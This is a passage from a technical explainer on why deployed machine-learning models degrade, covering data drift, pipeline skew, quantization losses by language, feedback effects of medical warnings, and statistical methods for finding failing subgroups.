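| 95% | 9,500 | 1.05 | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 1.4 points |
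| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 10 points |

In the last row, the standard error is as large as the click rate, and one extra click would raise the estimate by 10 points. Teams often limit this noise by capping the weights, but a cap brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 10, B's 50 clicks would count as only 500, and B would seem half as appealing as A.

The formula also treats every displayed item as noticed by the user. This is reasonable for full-screen videos, which start playing automatically, but Luo and colleagues point out that shoppers on a site like Amazon can easily ignore a suggestion. On such a site, the team also has to estimate how likely users are to notice an item in each position on the page.

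Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in their simulation and found that it could make users better off and their choices less similar, though they describe this work as preliminary. They advise platforms to at least store information about the recommender alongside users' clicks. Weighting cannot help with an item the system never shows, because the item gets no clicks to weight. In the first example, once the system showed only A, correcting the later clicks could not have revealed that users liked B just as much.

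## What makes a model decline after launch, and for whom?

A model can get worse after launch even if, unlike a recommender system, it doesn't change its own data. The world may change, its input data may become faulty, or its owner may replace it with a cheaper version. The decline often mainly affects some of the people the model serves.

### Two kinds of change in the world

Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in the relation between those cases and the correct answers. Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses flu in every patient with both a fever and a cough, and in nobody else. At launch, 20% of patients have both symptoms. Of these, 80% have flu, compared with 10% of other patients. The model is therefore correct for 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 88% of all patients.

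| | Patients with both symptoms | Share of these who have flu | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 80% | 88% |
| Only the mix changes | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Only the relation changes | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Both change | 50% | 40% | 65% |

A change in the mix of cases is called covariate shift. Here, winter brings in more patients with both symptoms, so the model makes more errors. Retraining it on the same two symptoms would not help, because flu is still the best guess for those patients.

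Outcome shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between cases and answers. In this example, another virus now causes most of the fevers with coughs, so flu is the wrong guess for most patients with both symptoms. A retrained model that stopped diagnosing flu would be 84% accurate instead of 80%.

When both changes happen, accuracy falls by 23 points. If the calculation changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 3 points and the relation for 20. If it changes the relation first, the relation accounts for 8 and the mix for 15. The order of the calculation can therefore affect which change appears to have caused most of a decline.

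A model can decline on one measure while holding steady on another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data from 2016 and 2017, and averaged 0.875 in a simulation of the next six years. But the average daily error in its forecast of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUC can miss such errors because it doesn't change if every predicted risk is too high by the same amount.

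Retraining the model every six months raised its average AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better (0.892). In a similar study of children's emergency admissions, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without retraining.

### Do 91% of models degrade?

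The often repeated claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, for a total of 128 combinations. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

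The researchers simulated thousands of launches on random dates. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date, without retraining. They then divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger.

The paper reports degradation in 91% of the combinations, but doesn't say how far the ratio had to rise, or for how long, to count as degradation. Elsewhere it treats a model as accurate while the ratio is below 2, but it doesn't connect that threshold to the 91%. The figure therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost.

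The study also does not estimate the share of deployed models that degrade. Airports and stocks supplied 26 of the 32 datasets, so many of the combinations are similar to each other. All the models predicted a number from timestamped records, and none classified images or generated text. A company that retrains its models every week would not let them age this way.

On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for about a year before its errors grew sharply. In some other cases, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between good and bad results widened, which an average would partly hide. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, especially when the training data covered only three months.

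A fixed model's expected error can't change if the mix of cases and their relation to the answers both stay the same. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that model ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. They chose datasets in which the predicted quantity had no abrupt changes, but its relation to the inputs could still have shifted. Their results do show that some models are much more sensitive to drift than others.

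### Finding the people who lose most

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT that looks for subgroups with large losses and tests possible explanations. The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding, for example 5% of cases and 5 points of accuracy. To look for harm from outcome shift, SHIFT then works as follows:

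1. Split the labelled cases from the old and new settings into two halves.
2. Use one half to train models that estimate how likely the original model is to make an error on each case, in the old setting and in the new one.
3. Put the cases whose estimated error has risen by more than the chosen minimum into a candidate subgroup.
4. Use the other half to test whether that subgroup's loss really exceeds the minimum.

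Splitting the data matters because searching many subgroups will nearly always turn up one that looks bad by chance. A parallel test for covariate shift checks for a subgroup whose mix of cases has moved towards those on which the model was already less accurate.

If either test finds a subgroup, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each variable or set of variables, SHIFT estimates how much accuracy would have fallen if only that part of the data had changed. It rejects the explanation if some subgroup lost significantly more accuracy than this. A person can then investigate the explanations that were not rejected. As with tests that find no significant loss, a failure to reject is weak evidence when there are few cases. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may flag more variables than necessary.

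They tried it on two models that had moved to a new place:

| Model | Average loss of accuracy | Detected subgroup's share of new cases | Subgroup's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance, from Nebraska to Louisiana | 13.7 points | 50.6% | 19.4 points |
| Hospital readmission, from an academic to a safety-net hospital | 6.1 points | 41.8% | 15.4 points |

Safety-net hospitals treat patients regardless of their ability to pay. If the readmission subgroup was equally common at both hospitals, it accounts for the whole average loss (0.418 × 15.4 = 6.4 points), and the average loss among the other patients was zero.

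In the insurance example, the affected people were typically unemployed or had parents outside the labour force. Public insurance covered 19.9% of people in the Nebraska data and 40.4% in the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation, so the researchers used those variables to update the model only for the affected subgroup. This raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model for everyone.

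The targeted update's advantage over full retraining is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.728 to 0.768 and 0.710 to 0.750). Full retraining also seemed to harm another subgroup, where its AUC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update. But the researchers found this subgroup by searching for one that full retraining harmed, which favours the targeted update, and the confidence intervals are very wide.

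SHIFT can also miss real losses. In one simulation, a change in the outcome affected 7.8% of cases and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected it in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two alternatives. Both case studies compare different places, so they don't show how well the method would track one model over time.

### Stale tables and mismatched inputs

In the readmission example, SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers then found that the hospitals had extracted that number differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a significant subgroup loss from covariate shift. Part of the apparent difference between patients therefore came from a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs.

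A pipeline can also fail because one part stops updating. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practices, reports that the Google Play app store once used a table that was six months out of date, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. A model with a stale table works fairly well at first because most entries are still roughly right. It gets worse as old entries become less accurate and new apps are added without entries.

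A 2% gain is relative, so an install rate of 5% would become 5.1%. Detecting that difference would take about 590,000 visitors in each group, by the formula for separate groups used earlier for accuracy tests. Google Play has enough visitors to run such a test, but a small shop could have the same fault for years without being able to measure its effect.

*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) also reports a 2% gain in installs at Google Play, but gives a different cause. Engineers compared the training data with logs from the live service on the same day and found that a few inputs were always present in training but always missing from the logs. Fixing the mismatch produced the gain, which was measured on the store's main page in an experiment with live users. The two accounts may describe separate faults, although Zinkevich also co-wrote *TFX*.

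Training-serving skew is a mismatch between how a model's inputs are prepared in training and in live use. It often arises because engineers write one program to process millions of past cases and another to process each live request within milliseconds. If one program replaces a missing age with the average and the other replaces it with zero, the model receives missing ages in a form it wasn't trained to interpret.

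Time can cause the same problem even when both programs are correct. Suppose a post has 10 comments when a model decides whether to show it, and 500 when engineers assemble the training data a week later. If they use the later count, the model learns to recognise popular posts by comments that haven't been written when it makes its decision. Zinkevich recommends saving the inputs at each prediction and training on those. YouTube's home page improved significantly after its engineers did this.

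Engineers can check for skew without true labels by running the same case through the training and live systems, which should give exactly the same prediction. But when Baylor and colleagues first built an automatic check of new models, no product team asked for it and few turned it on. Teams became eager to use it after a production failure that it could have prevented. Most of the bugs the researchers knew of had caused dramatic changes in quality, but they said they might have missed subtler ones.

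### Making the model cheaper

Companies often compress a model to save memory or computing power. Pruning sets some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero, while quantization stores the weights less precisely. A language model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, as *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) explains, so it can fit on one chip instead of two.

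Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.07. But if one unusually large weight stretches the range to between −8 and 8, weights of 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0.53. Quantization methods limit this damage by using a separate range for each small block of weights, or by choosing the values more carefully.

Rounding a model's weights changes an answer only if the resulting error is larger than that answer's lead in score over the alternatives. Rare cases are probably more exposed because the model has learned less about them, and the right answer often leads by a smaller margin. Many rounding methods also use sample text to decide which weights to protect from this error. If that text is all in English, weights that matter mainly for Arabic can look unimportant.

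Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) showed in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that compressing image-recognition networks to very different numbers of weights left their overall accuracy similar but changed their behaviour on a small subset of images. The researchers identified that subset by its sensitivity to pruning, so its existence alone doesn't show that the damage falls on a recognisable group of people or objects.

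Storing a language model's weights at 8 bits usually causes little or no loss of accuracy. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collected results for five models and found that their 8-bit versions scored within 0.77 points of the originals on MMLU. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports negligible losses at 8 bits for five models on four medical tests. The 4-bit versions lost substantially more, though how much more depended on the model. *Towards Green AI* (2026) likewise found that 8-bit quantization was reliable, while 4-bit results depended on the method and task.

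### Long inputs, changing facts and other languages

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The two 8-bit quantization methods lowered average scores by less than 1 point, and neither lowered scores by more than 1.3 points in any broad group of languages when the models had to find facts in long texts. The three 4-bit methods lowered average scores across all tasks by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses tended to grow with input length.

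The method with the largest loss, nf4, is the default 4-bit option in some popular software. When models searched long texts, nf4 lowered average scores by 14 points in widely used languages other than English and by 8.4 in low-resource languages, while no 4-bit method lowered the English average by more than 4.6. Llama 3.1 70B had a large influence on these averages. With nf4, it lost 59 points on the multilingual test, which alone adds about 12 points to an average loss over five models, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6.

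Another weakness appears when a text changes the same fact several times. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) gave models a series of updates, such as a person's favourite colour, and asked for the latest value. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its overall accuracy only from 97.6% to 96.5%, but its accuracy after 64 updates to facts expressed in words fell from 81.0% to 68.3%. Of the 42 answers that flipped, 40 went from right to wrong.

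The average is even more misleading for Phi-3.5-mini. At 4 bits, its overall accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.5%, but its accuracy after eight updates to facts expressed in words fell from 61.8% to 54.0%. For each model, the researchers chose the number of updates at which a loss would be easiest to detect, so these figures don't describe typical use. An analysis of all numbers of updates also found a loss. At the chosen numbers, two of the three models also had smaller but significant losses at 8 bits, so the general reassurance about 8-bit models doesn't apply to every task.

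Losses by language are uneven too, but rarity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested small Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. These are the points that two of them lost at 4 bits (a minus sign means a gain):

| | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
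| Qwen 3.5 4B | −0.2 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 7.0 |

Both models lost more in Swahili than in English, but Arabic had by far the largest loss in one model and a relatively small loss in the other. Gemma lost slightly less in Hindi (3.9 points) than in English.

In that study's most dramatic result, a smaller Qwen model's score in Russian fell from 23.6% to 7.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. This suggests that the model often failed to produce a valid answer. That is a fault for users, but the drop doesn't measure how much the model had forgotten.

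The gap between languages is clearer in translation. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that one 4-bit quantization method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a standard quality metric by 0.3 points when translating into English from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but by 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam.

At 3 bits the differences can be larger still. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One small model's perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value in English and 4.37 times in Arabic. A correction for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. The sample text used for quantization was in English, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all such gaps, because the method Soualhi used needs no sample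 text.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A medical risk model can seem to get worse because it is useful. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to be readmitted. Without extra care, 50 of those 100 would return, along with 45 of the other 900. The hospital then gives the flagged patients extra care:

| | No extra care | Care halves the risk | Care cuts the risk by 90% |
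|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Other patients readmitted | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of warnings followed by readmission | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% | 10% |

Total readmissions fall from 95 to 50 in the last column, but the model appears useless because flagged and unflagged patients now return equally often. SHIFT could correctly detect an outcome shift among the flagged patients, but it wouldn't show that the hospital's own care had caused it.

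Retraining on these results can harm patients. The new model learns that the flagged patients have a 5% risk and stops flagging them. If the hospital then withdraws the extra care, their risk returns to 50%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, describes how successful treatment can make a retrained model underestimate risk. It also describes how repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth. Here, the next version would be trained on the new readmissions and start flagging the same patients again.

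The opposite error can make a model look better than it is. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore give less treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction. The prediction then appears correct in the hospital's records, and retraining reinforces it.

Using a model can change the outcomes it predicts, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a traffic app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers follow the recommendation. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives mathematical limits on a model's error. These limits get looser as predictions change the data of a larger share of the people in the sample, so the sample offers less assurance about how well the model will work for other people.

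A hospital can avoid the problem during a trial by hiding the predictions from doctors. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, a trial plan for patients with heart failure, uses this design but acknowledges that it cannot show how the model would perform once doctors acted on its warnings.

After launch, developers can record each warning and treatment and include these records when retraining the model. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests the related idea of giving the model its earlier prediction as an extra input. This greatly improved accuracy in some demonstrations, but the outcomes were simulated, and the results depended heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions.

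Records of treatment help only if some similar patients went without it. If every flagged patient gets extra care, the data can't show what would have happened without that care. A recommender can show a few random films with little harm, but a hospital can't ethically deny effective care to random high-risk patients just to get comparison data. If a care programme has fewer places than eligible patients, however, the hospital could allocate the places by lottery and compare the patients who get one with those who don't.

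## How are failing subgroups found when nobody has labelled them?

Measuring a model's accuracy by subgroup requires someone to choose the subgroups, and the number of possible subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. If a hospital records ten attributes for each patient, with five possible values each, it can form 50 groups from single values, 1,125 from pairs and 15,000 from triples. A photograph or a sentence doesn't come with such attributes, so the failing cases may share something that nobody recorded.

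Researchers have developed two kinds of search for unlabelled subgroups where a model fails. One searches combinations of recorded attributes, such as age and hospital. The other uses a neural network to group similar cases. Both need the correct answer for each case, because they look for groups where errors are concentrated. Researchers in this field usually call a subgroup a slice, which explains many of the algorithms' names.

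### Searching combinations of attributes

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm called Slice Finder. It starts with groups defined by a single value and compares the model's average loss in each group with its loss on everyone else. It reports a group if the difference is statistically significant and large relative to the spread of the losses. It then adds a second condition to the groups that did not pass, and so on. In one example, a model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

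Because Slice Finder never subdivides a group it has already reported, it can miss a worse one inside. If it reports patients over 80, it won't check those over 80 at a particular hospital. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, instead give every group a score:

score = α(e₁/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/n₁ − 1)

Here e₁ is the error rate in the group and e the overall error rate, while n₁ is the number of cases in the group and n the total. A high error rate raises the score and a small size lowers it. The user chooses α, which sets the balance between the two. For 10,000 patients, an overall error rate of 10% and an α of 0.95, the scores might be:

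| Group | Patients | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 2,000 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Over 80, hospital B | 500 | 30% | 0.95 |
| Over 80, hospital B, diabetic | 100 | 50% | −1.15 |

SliceLine returns only groups with positive scores, so it would leave out the last group, although the model is wrong about half the patients in it. With α at 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, a group must contain more than about 5% of the model's errors to score above zero. Their paper calls an α of 0.5 balanced, but no group can score above zero at that setting. For example, a group with a tenth of the cases can have at most ten times the average error rate, and the penalty for its size cancels this exactly.

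The algorithm saves time by pruning, or skipping combinations that cannot succeed. Adding a condition can only remove cases and errors from a group. If hospital C has too few patients to meet the minimum size, usually 1% of the data, every group within it is also too small. If hospital C accounts for only 4% of all errors, no group within it can score above zero at an α of 0.95. On a census dataset with 378 attribute values, SliceLine evaluated 27,288 of the roughly 8.9 million possible combinations of three values.

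Pruning also made it possible to search 192 million advertising records in under 45 minutes. But only 209 of the 75.6 million attribute values in those records were common enough to meet the minimum group size. If that minimum was the usual 1%, the search excluded every group with fewer than 1.9 million records.

### Grouping cases by similarity

Images without recorded attributes need a different approach. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three steps: embed, slice and describe.

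An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input. Similar inputs get similar lists. Domino uses networks such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, so a photograph of a train in snow and the words "a train in snow" get similar embeddings.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of a fixed number of clusters. Each cluster has a centre and spread among the embeddings, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The probability of a case is

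Σ P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(true label | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)]^γ

where the sum covers all clusters. The algorithm adjusts the clusters to make the observed cases as probable as possible. Including the labels and predictions draws errors of the same kind together, such as trains that the model missed. If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on appearance. If it is very large, they depend almost entirely on the type of error, whether or not the images look alike.

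Domino describes a cluster in words by averaging the cluster's embeddings and subtracting the average embedding of its most common class. It then picks, from thousands of phrases, the one whose embedding best matches the result. For a cluster of images in which the model missed a train, subtracting the average train embedding might leave a result that mostly represents snow.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which subgroup should fail, because they had made it rare, mislabelled part of it or created a misleading cue. In many of these settings they simulated the model's errors. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

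For trained models on photographs, embeddings from a separate network scored nearly 15 points higher on the main measure than the tested model's own internal representation. The difference was much smaller for misleading cues, probably because a model has to represent a cue to rely on it. This fits the earlier X-ray results, where clustering a model's own representation revealed the chest-drain problem but not the errors on worn joints.

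### Using language models to propose subgroups

Language models have made it easier to create the missing attributes. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a tester states any criterion in words, such as "the customer is being sarcastic", and a language model labels the data by it. *HiBug2* (2025) combines the two kinds of search by giving images attributes and tags, then searching their combinations with pruning.

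Other recent methods change what counts as a subgroup. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from a hypothesis about what causes errors, scores how strongly each case fits it, and checks whether errors rise consistently with the score. Cases are scored by degree, so a tester doesn't have to decide, for example, exactly when a pedestrian counts as "partly hidden". *CB-SLICE* (2026) covers models that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then combine them into an answer. It groups cases where the model made the same mistakes about these concepts. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person checks whether a few selected cases belong to a failing group, and the algorithm learns to find the rest.

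*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models find the right failure patterns, using exam questions and school mathematics problems that people had already labelled by subject or skill. A label counted as a known failure pattern if the model being studied got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, but the difference suggests that better models' errors are less likely to fall into large, easily named groups.

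The researchers then hid the labels and tried to recover the patterns automatically. In the simplest method, they gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what those answers had in common. This method matched the known patterns better than an established clustering method in five of seven comparisons and tied in one. But the score measured recall, or how well a method covered the known patterns, so it did not penalise a method for also listing patterns that weren't real.

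### Are the hidden gaps larger than the recorded ones?

The most direct comparison of discovered and recorded subgroups comes from medical imaging. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (MICCAI, 2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained one network to detect enlarged hearts and another to detect malignant skin lesions. They tested the first on 22,281 chest X-rays from the CheXpertPlus dataset and the second on 68,496 images from the SLICE-3D dataset. They used a version of Domino to divide each test set into 15 subgroups without true labels, but measuring each subgroup's accuracy still requires those labels.

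Most of the discovered X-ray subgroups had an accuracy of around 90%, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Splitting the same data by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group that low. For skin lesions, one discovered subgroup of 738 images had an accuracy of 5%.

In a separate test, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays and made both marks misleading cues for the disease. The algorithm had no labels showing which images had either mark, but it found subgroups whose accuracy matched that of the true subgroups. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue visible in the images.

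One reviewer noted the lack of significance tests, and another asked how many cases each subgroup contained. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the enlarged-heart task, reported both. It found 15 subgroups with between 223 and 4,354 images each. Accuracy in these subgroups ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94% in subgroups based on recorded data. Accuracy differed significantly from that on the rest of the data in 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones.

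The reported accuracy gap is partly a product of the method, because Domino groups cases by the model's prediction as well as by appearance. In the subgroup with 61% accuracy, the model flagged 98% of both the diseased and the healthy patients as having an enlarged heart. The study's overall figures imply that about 58% of all the model's flags are correct, so the model is no less accurate on this subgroup than on flagged X-rays in general.

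The skin-lesion result probably has the same explanation. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so the model must have flagged nearly all of the benign ones to be wrong 95% of the time. When a disease is rare, most of the cases a model flags are often false positives.

Three of the 15 X-ray subgroups were associated with positive predictions, and they had the three lowest accuracies (61%, 76% and 77%). The lowest accuracy among the other 12 was 83%, which is higher than the 80% for patients with fluid in the lungs, a group already identifiable from the recorded data. The follow-up is therefore weaker evidence of large hidden gaps than its headline range suggests.

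The subgroups can still provide leads. Sensitivity was only 10% in one subgroup made up largely of heavy men, compared with 47% overall, although the 95% interval was about 10 points either way and grouping by prediction may have exaggerated the gap. None of the dataset's more than 80 recorded factors explained other differences, such as a 24-point gap in sensitivity between two subgroups of patients with tubes or other support devices.

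### Two hundred groups, ten false alarms

Any search through many small groups will find some that look bad by chance. If a model gets 40 of 50 cases right, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% interval is about ±11 points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50)). Suppose a tester checks 200 separate groups of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. Testing each at the 5% level yields about ten false alarms. The worst group will typically score about 64%, which would look like a serious fault to anyone who saw only that group.

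A paired comparison can't reduce this noise, because different subgroups contain different cases. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, therefore provides separate methods for comparing subgroups.

The simplest remedy is to test each finding again on a fresh sample. At the 5% level, an average of only 0.5 of the ten false alarms would show up again. The fresh sample also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, because the group wasn't chosen for results that chance had made worse in that sample. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example based on 115 questions about long documents, put to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers looked for patterns in one set of the questions and checked them on the rest. In the first set, error rates differed by at least 10 points for 20 of 34 question properties. Only one of these gaps was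 clearly larger than those produced by random shuffling, and it shrank from 36 points in the first set to 5 in the second.

A tester can also demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of q × rank / number of tests. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and reports that group and all those ranked before it. With 200 tests and a q of 10%, the five smallest might be:

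| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | No, unless a later one is within its limit |

If the tests are independent, false alarms will on average make up at most 10% of the reported groups. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.00025, and only the first group would meet it.

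The number of groups Slice Finder will test isn't known in advance, so it limits false discoveries with a method called alpha-investing. It starts with a small allowance for false discoveries, which each test reduces and each discovery increases. SliceLine does not correct for multiple tests. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum group sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. This is reasonable for millions of records, but SliceLine's default allows groups as small as 32 cases, for which the confidence interval at 80% accuracy is ±14 points.

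Repantis and colleagues also tried comparing the real properties with "decoys" made by randomly shuffling the properties among the questions. This performed worse than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In simulated audits based on the long-document test, with no real patterns to find, it produced at least one false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the standard procedure. Checking the results on fresh questions reduced these figures to 8.5% and 1.4%.

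All these safeguards make real faults harder to detect. In tests of 115 to 160 questions, the decoy method and fresh sample together confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, the gap had to be at least 36 points, and about 46 in the long-document test. Finding no failing subgroups in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound.

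Testing many groups takes more data from each one. If only one group is tested, a tester needs about 110 cases from it to detect with 80% power that its accuracy is 70% instead of 80%. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups, the tester needs about 320 cases from each group.

When more data isn't available, small groups can borrow information from the others. A multilevel model assumes that the groups' true accuracies vary around a common average, and moves each estimate towards that average:

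estimate = average + w × (observed − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical spread of true accuracy between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose the average is 80%, τ is 5 points and a group scores 60%. With 50 cases, s is 5.7 points and w is 0.44, so the estimate is 71%. With 1,000 cases, w is 0.94 and the estimate is 61%.

This prevents most small groups from looking terrible by chance, but it also makes a small group that really is terrible look better than it is. It works best when the groups are broadly alike, such as a set of similar hospitals, and is riskier when one group fails for a reason that doesn't apply to the rest.

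### Do the groups make sense to people?

A cluster of images is only useful if someone can work out what the images have in common and whether that causes the errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe clusters of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. The clusters came from Domino, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or random selections of the model's mistakes. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

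| Source of the cluster | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen mistakes. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used CLIP to find the photographs used for checking, and Domino also uses CLIP to form its clusters.

A description that fits a cluster well can still be wrong about the model. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot clusters (61%). The algorithms look for errors, so they may select the few snowy photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. A student would then reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model does poorly on snowy photographs.

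Three students examined each cluster. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' clusters, and all three disagreed for 30%. For one cluster, everyone agreed that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better because they know the subject, or worse because the differences are subtler, but this study doesn't show which.

A correct description of a failing subgroup helps only if people can use it. An earlier study taught people a language model's failure patterns and found that this did not improve how accurately they answered exam questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this measure can miss the benefit, since a person may rightly distrust the model's answer and still not know the correct one. They instead measured how well people could predict whether the model would fail on a question. In their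 user study, teaching improved these predictions but not the accuracy of people's answers with the model's help. A warning about a failing subgroup may therefore be most useful to someone who can consult another source, such as a specialist or another test.

### What no search can find

A search can't find a failing subgroup that is missing from the test data. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 will appear twice on average in a test set of 2,000 patients, and there is a 14% chance that it won't appear at all. A hospital that treats only adults can't use its own records to learn how a model performs on children.

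Wrong labels are harder to notice. If radiologists label every worn joint as normal and the model learns to do the same, a search for failing subgroups will rank worn joints among the groups the model handles best. A better model that recognised the wear would appear to fail on those patients. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people "a false sense of security", and advise using them alongside standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data. Getting such data may require collecting cases from other places or having a second expert relabel the existing ones without seeing the original labels.

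## What can reveal a decline while a model is in use?

The methods people can use to detect a decline in a deployed model, and the size of loss they can hope to find, depend on what they can observe. A delivery company learns within days whether its forecasts were right, a lender may wait years, and a customer who rents a language model sees only its answers.

### When true labels arrive quickly

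Any test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even when the model is stable. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a trap. Suppose a company learns the right answer for 400 cases a day, and its model normally gets 20% of them wrong. By chance alone, the daily error rate varies with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the company tests every day whether the error rate is significantly above 20%, at the usual 5% level, it will get a false alarm about every 20 days even if the model never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰).

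A stricter daily test avoids most false alarms but takes very long to notice a small loss, because it forgets yesterday's evidence. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − δ/2)

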